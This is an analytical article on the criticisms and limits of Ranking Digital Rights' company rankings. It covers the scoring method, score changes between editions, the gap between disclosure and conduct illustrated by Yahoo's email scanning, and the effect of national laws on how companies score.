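# Criticisms and limits of Ranking Digital Rights' company rankings

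## How a Ranking Digital Rights score is made

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a research and advocacy initiative that scores large technology and telecommunications companies on what they publish about governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Rebecca MacKinnon, an author and internet freedom activist, founded it in 2013. Its first ranking, then called the Corporate Accountability Index, appeared in November 2015 and covered eight internet companies and eight telecoms, according to RDR's *The RDR Standards Story* (2023). New America, a think tank in Washington, housed the project until January 2024, when the project moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, which publishes benchmarks of large companies. RDR has been independent since April 2026, as it announced in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*. Its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit Superbloom Design, gives it a legal and financial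 home.

RDR offers its scores to investors, advocates, researchers and policymakers as a tool for pressing companies to improve. Critics doubt how informative the scores are. They argue that a company's published policies may differ from its conduct, that careful drafting can earn points, and that a single ranking cannot fairly compare companies subject to very different laws. How far each objection applies depends a good deal on how RDR produces the scores.

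Until 2020 RDR ranked platforms and telecoms together. In 2022 it split them, partly because readers had found a single report on 26 companies too dense. The current platform ranking, the 2025 Big Tech edition, covers 14 companies and 43 of their services (Ranking Digital Rights, *Executive Summary*, 2025). Microsoft came first with 50 points out of 100. A telecom edition followed in June 2026, and Telefónica came first among its 12 operators with 57 points.

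### From documents to answers

RDR scores companies only on information they have made public. Researchers answer questions about that information, grouped under 58 indicators. Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020) lists 11 indicators on governance, 24 on freedom of expression and information, and 23 on privacy. A few apply to only one kind of company, such as the two on managing and shutting down networks, which are for telecoms.

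Each indicator states a norm, which is broken into questions called elements. The first governance indicator is that a company should publish a formal commitment to respect users' rights to freedom of expression and privacy. It has three elements. The first two cover whether the company makes an explicit human rights commitment that includes freedom of expression and one that includes privacy. The third covers human rights in the development and use of algorithmic systems. Other indicators have more elements. The one on users' control over their own information has at least eight.

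Researchers look for answers in the policies of the parent company and of selected services. For telecoms, they also read the policies of an operating company in the home country. If a company has different policies for different countries, RDR scores the version for its home market. In 2020, Google's score drew on five services (Search, Gmail, YouTube, Android and Google Drive), while Twitter's score drew on one.

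Every edition has a cut-off date, which RDR tells companies well in advance, and anything they publish later is ignored. For the 2025 edition, the date fell in August 2024. X, formerly Twitter, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023 and issued its next one in September 2024, a few weeks too late to count. Transparency reports give figures on demands for user data or content removal, and often on how a company enforces its own rules. The 2025 edition came out on 28 April 2025, when its scores were already about eight months old. Anyone who looks up Microsoft's score of 50 in December 2026 will see a rating of policies from more than two years earlier. The 2026 telecom edition describes policies as they stood on 31 August 2025, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026).

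The research itself has seven steps, which Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* gives as follows:

1. Primary researchers collect data on each company and make a preliminary assessment on all indicators.
2. A second team of researchers checks the facts of that assessment.
3. RDR staff resolve any differences between the two teams.
4. Staff go through the indicators across all companies, to see that everyone has applied the same standard.
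5. Companies receive their initial results and can comment, though only a public document can change a score.
6. Staff repeat the comparison across companies.
7. RDR calculates the final scores.

According to its *2020 Research Process* (2020), Ranking Digital Rights compared results across companies only once that year, after the companies had commented. It has since added an earlier round, so companies now comment on results that staff have already compared with those of their peers. This is a sensible guard against uneven scoring, but all seven steps still concern reading documents.

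For each element, researchers choose one of five answers:

| Answer | When it applies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (full disclosure) | The disclosure meets the element | 100 |
| Partial | The disclosure meets only some of the element, or is not comprehensive enough | 50 |
| No disclosure found | Researchers find nothing on the company's website that answers the question | 0 |
| No | A disclosure exists, but it does not tell users what the element asks | 0 |
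| Not applicable | The element does not fit the company or service | Left out |

Partial credit is always 50 points, so a policy that misses one detail can earn the same score as one that covers only a small part of the question. The researchers' judgement matters most in awarding partial credit.

"No" and "no disclosure found" both score zero, and neither is a finding of bad conduct. In 2025 Samsung disclosed nothing about how it handles private requests, which are requests from parties other than governments to hand over user data or restrict content and accounts. Its zeros would be the same whether it refuses nearly all of these requests or grants nearly all of them. The element-level answers show which kind of zero a company received, but the averages don't show the difference.

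### From answers to a total

In a hypothetical example, an indicator has four elements and a company has two services. Service A gets "yes", "partial", "no" and "no disclosure found", so it scores (100 + 50 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 37.5. Service B gets "yes", "yes", "partial" and "no", so it scores (100 + 100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 4 = 62.5. The company's score on the indicator is the mean of the two service scores, 50.

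This order of averaging, scoring each service first and then averaging the services, comes from the methodology that Ranking Digital Rights published for the 2015 edition. Later editions keep this method. Ranking Digital Rights' company page *Yahoo, Inc* (2022) describes scores as an average across services "with each service weighted equally", and the 2026 telecom pages use the same wording.

The order of averaging matters only when an element does not apply to one of the services. If the fourth element did not apply to Service B, B's score would be 250 ÷ 3, or 83.3, and the company would get 60.4. Averaging all seven remaining answers together would give 57.1.

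Equal weighting also means that a small service counts as much as a huge one. YouTube publishes a fair amount about the videos it restricts, but Google's other services publish much less about what they restrict. Those services lower the score of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on the relevant indicators, no matter how many people use YouTube.

RDR scored most governance indicators differently, at least under the 2015 rules. It averaged all levels, including the parent company, because it expects human rights commitments to come from the top. If a parent company's commitment clearly covered the services, RDR credited it at the lower levels too. At X, the levels differed in 2025. The platform X.com still had a commitment to respect human rights, but its parent company had made no corresponding one. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) lists this gap in its account of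 X's decline.

The company's total is then the average of its indicator scores. Each indicator carries the same weight, so categories with more indicators count for more. The effect is clearest for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* gives it 54 for freedom of expression, 46 for privacy and only 11 for governance. Those three scores average 37, but ByteDance's published total is 43. Weighting each category by its number of indicators, leaving out the two network indicators for telecoms, gives about 42.3, which matches the published total within rounding. Governance has fewer than a fifth of the indicators, so a company can score very badly on it and still rank near the middle.

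An element's weight also depends on how many elements its indicator has. A platform is scored on roughly 56 indicators, so each is worth about 1.8 points of the total. The indicator on human rights commitment has three elements, so one new sentence of company-wide policy can add 0.6 points. The indicator on users' control over their information has at least eight, so meeting one of them adds at most 0.2 points, or about 0.06 if the company makes the change on only one of four services. The scoring rule doesn't account for how much either change matters to users or what it costs the company. Ranking Digital Rights concedes that the way it calculates final scores "is not always intuitive".

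### When a score moves and the company does not

The table lists the seven highest-placed platforms of 2025 and their totals in earlier editions, from Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025). X appears as Twitter in the editions before 2025.

| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 62 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alphabet | 61 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| Meta | 57 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
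| Apple | 46 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| Kakao | 50 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| ByteDance | – | – | – | 43 |
| X | 55 | 53 | 56 | 40 |

The scores of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta in the table fell sharply in a single year mostly because RDR changed its questions, not because the companies became far less open. In 2020 RDR went from 35 indicators to 58, and the new ones covered targeted advertising and algorithmic systems, such as the software that ranks and recommends posts. Companies published very little about either. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* (2020) explains that most scores fell as a result, and that they fell furthest among the companies that had been on top. Twitter had disclosed more on some of the new questions and lost only two points. It had trailed Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta in 2019, and in 2020 it was ahead of all three.

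RDR grouped old and new indicators into families so that some 2019 scores could be compared with 2020 scores. For example, it kept the 2019 indicator on remedy for users, G6, unchanged as G6a and added G6b, a new indicator on appeals against content moderation. This makes it fair to compare G6 scores with G6a scores, but not to compare total scores between the two years.

The indicators have stayed the same since 2020, but the totals are still not strictly comparable across editions. For the 2025 edition, RDR refined some of its research criteria and re-evaluated a small number of 2022 scores to match. It then published a separate set of score changes, corrected for such differences, which are better than the headline totals for judging whether a company has improved. Between 2022 and 2025, X lost 16 points on the headline totals but 14.62 on the corrected figures, while VK, the Russian platform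 company, lost one point and 2.08 points respectively. Rounding alone cannot explain either gap. Apple declined by 0.27 points on the corrected figures, although its rounded total stayed at 44. This is probably why the page on score changes lists three companies in decline and the press release for the same edition, Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025), lists two.

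Scores can also change because RDR adds or removes services, as it did between 2020 and 2022, or because a document gets old. Google had described its encryption of Gmail and Google Drive only in a blog post, not in a formal policy. By 2022 the post was out of date by RDR's standards, and Google lost the credit, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *How did digital platforms scores change since last year?* (2022). The lost credit does not show that Google had weakened its encryption. The rule is still defensible, since users cannot easily hold a company to an old blog post.

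Ranks are even less stable, because they depend on which other companies are on the list. Microsoft rose to first place in 2025 with the same 50 points it had in 2022, because X had dropped to seventh. RDR also removed Yahoo from the 2025 edition, despite what it called Yahoo's "comparatively favorable performance" in earlier ones. Yahoo did not fit the World Benchmarking Alliance's criteria for selecting companies because it is owned by the private equity firm Apollo Global Management. Yahoo had the top privacy score of all the platforms in 2022, so its removal alone moved every other company up one place in that category. The addition of ByteDance moved each company that scored below it down one place. X would have come sixth with the same 40 points if ByteDance had not been on the list.

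## Checking a score against what the company does

An RDR Index score covers only what a company has published, and the oldest criticism of the Index is that this may have little to do with how the company behaves. Rebecca MacKinnon responded to this criticism within weeks of the first edition, in a November 2015 post on a London School of Economics blog. According to MacKinnon, critics had objected that the Index "only evaluates disclosure" and does not look "inside the black box".

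She answered that the Index is a diagnostic test, not a certification tool, so a high score is no endorsement. Google, for example, came first in 2015 but did poorly on disclosing when and how it shares user information with third parties. She called research into hidden practices vital, cited the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab as a group that does it, and hoped other researchers would use the Index's results to find questions to study. She saw commitment and disclosure as a baseline that society should demand. Without them, the public has a much harder time holding companies and the governments that regulate them to account.

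This answers critics who fault RDR for skipping investigations it never promised. The baseline argument is also sound, within limits, because a journalist or regulator can catch a company breaking a promise only if the company has made one. Some evidence also suggests that campaigners find the Index useful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Kogen, who studied the 2018 edition using internal RDR documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the Index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could adapt for their own purposes.

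Even on this reply, two companies with identical scores may treat their users quite differently, and nobody could learn this from the Index. MacKinnon was also writing about practices that companies keep quiet, but a company can publish a promise and break it. RDR's scoring rule gives that company full credit for the promise, while a company that behaves the same way but promises nothing gets zero.

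RDR uses only public documents, which makes its scores easier to check. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which rates AI developers on a similar principle, explains that outsiders can verify public disclosures and that anyone could score the same company again in the same way. If RDR accepted private assurances, readers would have to trust both the company and RDR.

People who use the scores can easily overlook MacKinnon's caution. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Social Media Corporations* (2018), the legal scholar Erika George wrote that RDR orders companies by "performance with respect to rights". Her example was Facebook, which ranked below Google partly because its disclosure was less effective. RDR has encouraged this reading. In 2020 it described the Index as scoring how companies "respect users' fundamental rights", in a passage that Wang and colleagues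 quote.

### Yahoo's second place

Yahoo scored 58% in 2015, behind Google and slightly ahead of Microsoft. Ranking Digital Rights gave it the highest mark of any company for human rights impact assessments, in which a company studies how its products and policies may harm people's rights. Yahoo also scored highest in the Index for notifying users when third parties ask for their data.

Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (October 2016) gave a very different account of the company. It reported that Yahoo had written a program in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters specified by US intelligence officials. Two former employees and a third person said that the company was complying with a classified directive and that the program scanned hundreds of millions of accounts. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and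 its general counsel had gone to the email engineers without involving the security team, which found the program that May and at first thought it was the work of hackers. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned when he learned that Mayer had authorised it. Reuters could not determine what data Yahoo had handed over, if any.

Yahoo first responded that it complied with US law. It then called the article misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", according to IAPP's *Yahoo allegedly scanned emails for US intel but questions remain*. Human Rights Watch pointed out that Yahoo had not explained what was misleading, and that its wording did not rule out past scanning. Reuters' *This Civil Liberties Group Is Urging Verizon to Fix Yahoo User Protection* (2016) reported that, according to federal officials, the search had been directed by the Foreign Intelligence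 Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret. It is therefore hard to read Yahoo's denial as meaning that no search ever took place.

Yahoo's security team had found the email-scanning program about six months before RDR ranked the company second. How much this undermines the score depends on the indicator. Yahoo led on notification mainly because of Tumblr, a blogging platform it then owned, while the scanning concerned Yahoo Mail. Human Rights Watch also noted that companies receiving such orders are probably legally barred from disclosing them. Staying silent about a secret order does not necessarily violate a notification policy, if the policy makes an exception for legal bans.

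Yahoo's transparency report conflicts more plainly with what the company did. In it, Yahoo pledged to "fight any requests that we deem unclear, improper, overbroad, or unlawful". Yahoo had challenged a surveillance demand in 2007 and lost, and Reuters' sources said executives complied in 2015 partly because they expected to lose again. Some employees thought the company could have won. The words "we deem" also let Yahoo decide which requests to fight. RDR's researchers could not tell from the pledge whether Yahoo was still honouring it.

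One of Yahoo's weak results turned out to be more useful than its total score or rank. Ranking Digital Rights had recorded that the company offered no option for encrypting user content, and noted that such an option was especially important for email. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so Yahoo could not have searched the text of encrypted messages on its own servers. A careful reader in 2015 could have learned from this result that scanning was possible, though not that it had happened. This fits MacKinnon's advice to look at individual indicators.

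### What X's fall measures

X lost 14.62 points between 2022 and 2025 on RDR's corrected figures, the largest overall decline in the Index's history, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025). RDR mostly describes documents disappearing. X stopped disclosing how its leadership oversees human rights and stopped sharing information about its talks with outside groups. It published much less about how it restricts content under its own rules and at the request of others. It also took down many of the transparency reports Twitter had issued since 2011.

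RDR's account also includes some changes in conduct. X eliminated its human rights team, and under Elon Musk's ownership it complied with a larger share of government demands. But the higher compliance rate did not in itself lower X's score. X would have scored better if it had complied with just as many demands and published full figures about them.

Withdrawing information is still conduct that matters to users, because once old reports are gone, outsiders have a harder time working out how often a company gives in to governments, or whether it does so more than it used to. At X, the score and the handling of government demands got worse together. But Yahoo scored well while doing something its users would object to, so X's case doesn't justify using the score as a measure of conduct.

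Scores also leave out what companies do after the cut-off date. X's score omits its September 2024 transparency report and still reflects the finding that it had released no data on government requests for user information. The lag can instead make a company look better than it is. Ranking Digital Rights noted that in January 2025 Meta began to dismantle its third-party fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, and changed its policies to allow dehumanising language, but Meta's 47 points are based on its earlier rules.

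### Whether careful drafting earns points

In *Putting the "S" in ESG* (2017), Casey O'Connor and Sarah Labowitz, then at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, examined 12 frameworks for rating companies' social performance, including RDR. Coders sorted 1,753 indicators by whether they measured a company's efforts, such as policies and training, or its effects on people. They classified 92% of all the indicators as measuring efforts, and 98% of those in the six frameworks that focus on human rights, one of which is RDR. O'Connor and Labowitz suggested this might be because these frameworks rely heavily on what companies publish. But they credited RDR with avoiding the vague language common in other frameworks.

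One RDR element credits companies for clearly disclosing whether they share each type of user information they collect. O'Connor and Labowitz objected that it doesn't specify when and with whom a company should share. Taken literally, it gives a company that shares everything and admits it the same credit as one that shares nothing. A company could also make its rules worse and keep the same credit by stating them just as clearly. In 2025 Ranking Digital Rights itself complained that Big Tech companies were revising policies "to justify their existing behavior", which brings policy into line with practice without improving the practice.

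The further claim that a skilled drafter can raise a company's score is an inference from the scoring rule. How much drafting can raise a score depends on what an element requires. The table paraphrases questions that RDR has used in various editions.

| What RDR asks | What earns credit | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company make an explicit human rights commitment that includes privacy? | A sentence | That the sentence exists |
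| Does it commit to push back on overbroad government requests? | A sentence | Very little, unless a case reaches a court or the press |
| How many demands for user data does it receive? | Published figures | Whether the figures look plausible beside earlier years and other companies |
| How many advertisements has it removed for breaking its rules? | Published figures | Whether ads that break the rules are still running |
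| Can users encrypt their content? | A description of the feature | Whether the feature exists and works |
| Can users get a copy of their data? | A description of the process | Whether a request produces the data |

Careful drafting raises scores most on the two commitments, which a company can make without changing anything else it does. Publishing figures is harder, because someone has to count the demands or removals and the results may embarrass the company. In the 2025 edition, half of the 14 platforms had no transparency report with the number and types of government demands for user data, and 11 disclosed nothing about the advertisements they had removed. This limits how much good drafting can raise a company's score. After ten years of rankings, no platform scores above 50, and companies with legal departments as large as Microsoft's would presumably have done better if wording were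 enough.

Published figures can also mislead. Meta reports much of its enforcement under a single category, "content actioned", so readers cannot separate deleted posts from banned accounts or fact-checking labels. Yahoo apparently left the email scanning out of its transparency report, according to *Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016), a press article on US Rep. Lieu's website. Even a complete count of demands would have listed one directive as one demand, no matter how many accounts it reached.

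A false claim about a product feature is easier to catch. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) listed default end-to-end encryption in Messenger among Meta's improvements, and a security researcher can examine the app to check whether Meta has turned it on. But RDR's score still depends on what the company publishes. VK's score fell partly because it stopped publishing key information about encryption, which doesn't show whether the encryption itself changed.

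Bommasani and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this weakness in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a similar index for AI companies. They warned that developers could game the index by stating that they do not share information about a practice and giving a justification. They also found that some developers shared much less than others on the same indicator but still got the point, because each indicator was worth one point or none and they had crossed the threshold. RDR reduces this problem by giving partial credit. Its elements are also narrow, so a general statement of good intentions will meet few of them. The 2025 edition covers more than 300 aspects of company policies, according to Ranking Digital Rights (2025).

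Scoring companies on their documents can also penalise a company that does more than it publishes. Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 AI companies on their promises to the White House, gave the software company Salesforce no credit for a scheme that rewards people who report security flaws, because the company had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. Adding a sentence to say so might have earned it the point. They defended the rule as fair because "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". Critics of such rankings object to more or less the same thing. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies disclose AI risks, acknowledges that its reliance on public documents probably led it to underestimate what companies do.

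The charge of transparency washing goes further than drafting. Zalnieriute (2021), in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, developed the idea from transparency initiatives at IBM, Google and Facebook, not from RDR's ranking. She argues that a focus on transparency draws attention away from technology companies' power and the substance of what they do, towards small procedural matters that are unlikely to change anything. This could be so even if everything a company published were true. Applied to RDR, the argument would mean that a company might improve on dozens of elements without changing the business that worries its critics. RDR's best defence is that since 2020 it has asked about targeted advertising and algorithms, which are central to that business, and that no platform has earned more than half the available points on targeted advertising. This defence is only partial, because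 those questions are also about disclosure.

### Looking inside companies

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, instead has independent assessors review how its member companies handle freedom of expression and privacy. It brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. According to George, it grew out of the case of Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist who was sentenced to ten years in prison after a Yahoo subsidiary gave the authorities details that helped them trace his email. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft were the founding company members.

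The same three companies took the top three places in RDR's first ranking. In *Competition, Collaboration, and Corporate Accountability Rankings*, Sullivan (2015) thought this was not a coincidence, noting that they were the only companies in the sector whose policies and practices an accredited third party had assessed. Sullivan disclosed that he had been GNI's policy and communications director and was still a consultant to it. The overlap is weak evidence that high scorers behave better, because GNI members commit to principles on expression and privacy, which would tend to produce the sort of commitments that RDR rewards, regardless of what the assessors found.

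Sullivan accepted that outsiders had reason to be frustrated, because GNI published little about how its members compared with one another. He defended some secrecy, arguing that fierce competitors such as Google and Microsoft need a forum where they can work together. Anyone choosing between companies can therefore read RDR's detailed results, which are based only on documents, but can learn little of what GNI's assessors find with their greater access.

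An inside assessment might not have caught the scanning at Yahoo either. The public learned of it because former employees talked to Reuters. If Mayer kept the directive from her own head of security, an outside assessor may have had little chance of hearing about it, especially since it was classified.

O'Connor and Labowitz recommended that raters use news reports, campaign groups' findings and government data as well as company disclosure. *Unmitigated?* suggests incident reports and enforcement actions as independent evidence. RDR moved some way towards this when it became independent in April 2026. It announced "collaborative flash investigations" of companies it had not covered before, in industries such as surveillance, streaming, financial technology and gaming, and said they would go beyond its usual subjects of privacy and freedom of expression. A new programme will examine transparency,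 power and partnerships among companies that supply generative AI. RDR said it would still welcome dialogue with companies, but that its role is to advance accountability, "not facilitate transparency washing". It did not say in the announcement whether an investigation's findings could change a company's score in the Index.

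## Comparing companies that operate under different laws

Companies' scores partly reflect the laws they work under. Some governments forbid companies to reveal what officials ask of them, and others require disclosures that companies might not have made on their own. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) said in 2020 that its method "does not compensate for these factors" and that it scores companies on what they do or don't do, "regardless of the reason". RDR also analyzes how each company's home country may have affected its results, but this doesn't change the score.

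Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) withholds points for a missing disclosure even when the law forbids the company to make it, rather than treating the element as "not applicable". In its guidance on government demands, RDR asks researchers to document any legal ban, but explains that the law has still made the company "fall short of best practice". It encourages companies in this position to press for better laws.

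There is a good case for not adjusting scores to account for legal restrictions. RDR applies one standard, drawn from international human rights principles under which companies have their own responsibility to respect users' rights. People who want to know how often an app gives their messages to the police lack that information whether the company or the government chose secrecy. Adjusting scores would also favour companies from secretive countries, since the more a government classified, the fewer questions its companies would have to answer. It would also give companies a reason to exaggerate what the law forbids.

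The drawback is that a company's rank then reflects its government's choices as well as its own. Lucy Purdon, who managed a technology programme at the Institute for Human Rights and Business, touched on this problem in the LSE Media Policy Project's round-up of reactions to the first Index (2015). She welcomed the Index but pointed out that the law can prevent companies from revealing details such as particular government warrants. She added that "no one company can change the landscape alone", which makes RDR's advice to press for better laws look optimistic for a company acting by itself. She did not ask RDR to adjust its scores.

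Which argument matters more depends on the reader. Someone choosing a messaging app needs to know what the company tells its users, and the reason it leaves something out matters little. An investor judging the company's managers needs some way to set aside what they are legally barred from doing.

### What the law forbids

Ranking Digital Rights' *América Móvil, S.A.B. de C.V* (2019), a set of reports on all 24 companies in that year's ranking, describes each company's legal obstacles. American companies could not publish the exact number of demands they received under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act or in national security letters, which the FBI can use to demand customer records without a court order. They also could not reveal how they responded. RDR asks for exact numbers, so companies lose points for obeying the law. Because the ban covers all American companies, it shouldn't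 much affect how they rank against each other, but it puts them at a disadvantage against companies from countries without such a ban.

Indian law barred the telecom Bharti Airtel from revealing specific orders to block content or shut down networks, and from publishing data on government requests for user information. The law did not stop the company from explaining how it handled such demands, or from promising to tell users when it restricted their access. Airtel still disclosed nothing about how it handled demands to restrict content and almost nothing about how it handled demands for user data.

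Chinese law forbade Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, to disclose information about government demands, and RDR thought it "unrealistic" to expect details. But the law did not prevent Tencent from disclosing how long it kept users' information, and the company disclosed almost nothing about that. Legal restrictions can explain only some of the zeros that Airtel and Tencent received.

Other obstacles are harder to classify. RDR wrote that Malaysia's Official Secrets Act "may prohibit some disclosure" of government requests. It found that companies in the United Arab Emirates are discouraged from making human rights commitments, which is not the same as a ban. Russian companies may not know how often the authorities look at user data, because the authorities may have direct access to it. Orange published some figures on government requests in France but none for its other markets,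 and RDR could say only that Orange should specify any laws that barred publication. To adjust scores for the law, RDR would have to decide which of these cases deserved an allowance, and companies would have good reason to dispute its decisions.

### How much a ban can cost

Suppose an indicator has five elements, and a company fully meets three of them but the law forbids it to disclose the other two. Under RDR's rule, the company scores 300 ÷ 5 = 60. If RDR left out the forbidden elements, the company would score 300 ÷ 3 = 100. Scoring it 60 penalises it for obeying the law, but scoring it 100 would give it full marks even though its users still lack two of the five pieces of information.

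If the same thing happened on ten indicators, the total would differ by 10 × 40 ÷ 56, or 7.1 points. The indicators are equally weighted, and each company is scored on 56 of the 58, because the two on encryption and account security apply only to platforms and the two on networks apply only to telecoms. In the 2025 ranking, the largest gap between neighbouring scores was four points, between Yandex on 37 and Alibaba and Baidu on 33. Seven extra points would have lifted Tencent from eleventh place to about level with Yandex in eighth.

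A law can also require a particular practice. RDR's indicator on identity has a single element, which covers whether a company makes users verify their identity with government identification or something similar. A mobile operator legally required to register prepaid customers this way would presumably score zero on the indicator and lose about 1.8 points from its total.

The ten-indicator example probably overstates the effect of secrecy laws, because it assumes that the company discloses everything it legally can, which Airtel and Tencent did not do in 2019. RDR also groups only seven indicators under government demands. Tencent averaged 12 points on these in 2025, according to Ranking Digital Rights. Leaving out all seven would raise its total from 30 to roughly (56 × 30 − 7 × 12) ÷ 49, or 32.6. Alphabet averaged 82 on the same indicators, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*,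 a summary of the 2025 results, and its total would fall from 49 to about 44 without them. The gap between the two companies would shrink from 19 points to about 12, so the indicators on government demands account for a substantial part of the gap, but well over half of it would remain without them.

This calculation doesn't remove every effect of Chinese law and politics. In 2019 RDR thought that China's political and legal environment also strongly discouraged companies from making human rights commitments, which count towards their governance score.

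Comparing companies from the same country gives a better idea of how much choice the law leaves them. The table shows the highest and lowest averages on the seven government-demand indicators in 2025. It leaves out ByteDance, which is based in Beijing but, according to TikTok, has no single global headquarters.

| Home country | Highest | Lowest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Alphabet, 82 | Amazon, 21 | 61 |
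| South Korea | Kakao, 55 | Samsung, 8 | 47 |
| Russia | Yandex, 35 | VK, 10 | 25 |
| China | Alibaba, 16 | Tencent, 12 | 4 |

American and South Korean companies evidently have a lot of freedom over how much they disclose. The three Chinese companies all score about equally badly, as one would expect if the state were limiting their disclosure, though three is a small sample. Samsung scored lower than any of them. RDR had found no legal obstacle in South Korea to Samsung disclosing how it handled demands to restrict content, and cited Kakao as proof that a Korean company could do so. A very low score on government demands is therefore not good evidence that the law bans disclosure.

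Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, also shows that rank doesn't simply follow jurisdiction. MacKinnon pointed out in 2015 that it came fifth overall but led on eight of the 31 indicators. In 2025 it tied with Apple and finished ahead of X and Amazon. Among telecoms, the World Benchmarking Alliance lists South Africa's MTN on 42 and Mexico's América Móvil on 41, just above Deutsche Telekom on 40.

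### When the law raises a score

Deutsche Telekom scores 52 points on privacy, compared with 37 for MTN. Strict European data protection law probably helps, although RDR found in 2019 that the company's privacy disclosures went beyond what that law required. Deutsche Telekom scores only 16 points on freedom of expression.

RDR gave other examples of helpful laws in 2019. South Korea required companies to offer a way to complain and to disclose how they collect and share user information, which helped Kakao. Samsung was subject to the same requirements but published no clear way for users to complain about violations of their privacy or freedom of expression. A 2017 French law made human rights oversight and risk assessment mandatory for large multinationals. Orange scored 82% for governance in 2019 but only 17% for freedom of expression. RDR found no law that stopped Orange from explaining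 how it handled requests to block content.

RDR doesn't adjust a company's score when the law requires or forbids a disclosure. This consistency is a reasonable defence of the rule. If RDR made allowances for Tencent's legal disadvantages, it would be hard to justify ignoring Orange's legal advantages.

The largest improvements in 2025 came from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, whose governance scores rose by 21, nearly 15 and 11 points respectively. Alibaba's governance gain added about four points to its total score, which rose from 26 to 33. Alibaba and Tencent made their first human rights commitments, and Baidu disclosed that it worked with outside experts to look for human rights risks.

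Ranking Digital Rights attributed these gains largely to China's regulatory crackdown on its technology industry and to pressure from international investors. In *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*, an analysis for RDR, Zhang (2025) connects the two, arguing that the companies improved their governance disclosures to win back foreign investors. The crackdown began in 2020 and included antitrust fines and new data security laws. By the time it officially ended in August 2023, China's major technology companies had lost more than a trillion dollars in market value. In 2022 the ratings firm Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent and Baidu over their role in censorship, and dozens of investors then sold more than a billion dollars' worth of Tencent shares.

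On this account, the crackdown raised scores mainly by frightening investors, whereas the French and South Korean laws required particular measures or disclosures. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang supports it mostly with the timing of events. Alibaba and Baidu also gave RDR feedback on its evaluation for the first time in this edition, which may have helped them see what would earn credit. Zhang also notes that the three companies were catching up from very low scores and still trailed most American companies on governance.

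All three mostly kept what Ranking Digital Rights called their "long-held silence" on government demands, but Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025) reported that Tencent had promised to "carefully review" government demands for user information and to notify users when the law permits. This suggests that a Chinese company can now describe at least part of its process. The promise may mean little in practice, because users can't tell how often the law permits notification.

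MacKinnon (2021) reported in *Chinese tech giants among most improved companies in digital rights index* that Chinese companies had taken meaningful steps to protect users from threats "unrelated to Chinese government surveillance" and had become slightly more open about content moderation not involving official censorship. Their total scores can therefore rise because of real improvements in disclosure, even if users learn nothing more about what the government asks companies for.

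### Users outside the home country

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores companies on their home-market policies, so the scores also leave out much of what companies tell users abroad. Meta's score, for example, reflects its privacy policy for users in the United States, but a user in Germany or Brazil may have a different policy and different legal rights over personal data. RDR likewise checks whether privacy policies are available in the main languages of the home country, so a company loses no credit on that element if users elsewhere can't read them.

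Products can also differ between countries. In 2025 the British government pressed Apple to build a way into users' data. Ranking Digital Rights noted that Apple responded by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from users in the UK. This optional setting extends end-to-end encryption to more of what people store in iCloud. Apple had the second-highest security score in the 2025 edition, with 75 points. The withdrawal came after the edition's cut-off date, but a later date would probably not have changed the score, because the setting remained available in the United States.

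The gap is likely to be wider for telecoms, which often run a separate operating company in each country. In 2019 América Móvil offered services in Mexico and 35 other countries, but RDR examined only its Mexican operator, Telcel. MTN served 24 countries, and RDR examined its South African business. The scores still partly reflect other countries, because RDR also counts the parent company's policies, and some elements cover how a company handles demands from foreign governments or whether it publishes figures for each country. RDR criticised Kakao in 2019 for publishing no data on government requests from outside South Korea.

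Scoring every national version of every policy would take far more work, and RDR would still have to decide how to combine the results. Local researchers can fill part of the gap. RDR lets others reuse its method under a Creative Commons licence, and researchers in more than 40 countries have adapted it. *encore 2018* (2018) cites, for example, the Digital Rights Foundation's 2016 assessment of the privacy policies of telecoms in Pakistan. Such studies can examine the policies that apply to local customers, including customers of foreign-owned operators whose parent companies RDR scores on their home-country policies.

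## How companies contest their scores and how RDR replies

A company that thinks RDR has misread its policies can object before RDR publishes its score. Before the research begins, RDR contacts every company it plans to evaluate and explains the process and timetable. After several rounds of checking, it sends each company its initial results and invites written comments and further source documents. The research team often also holds a call or meeting where the company can question both the method and the findings. RDR staff review all comments that arrive by the deadline and decide whether to change any scores. They consider a change only if the company can point to a public document that supports it.

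RDR's published procedure includes no appeal outside RDR, so RDR settles disputes over its own scores. The final comparison across companies should reveal whether one company was given a concession that its peers were not, but this is still an internal check.

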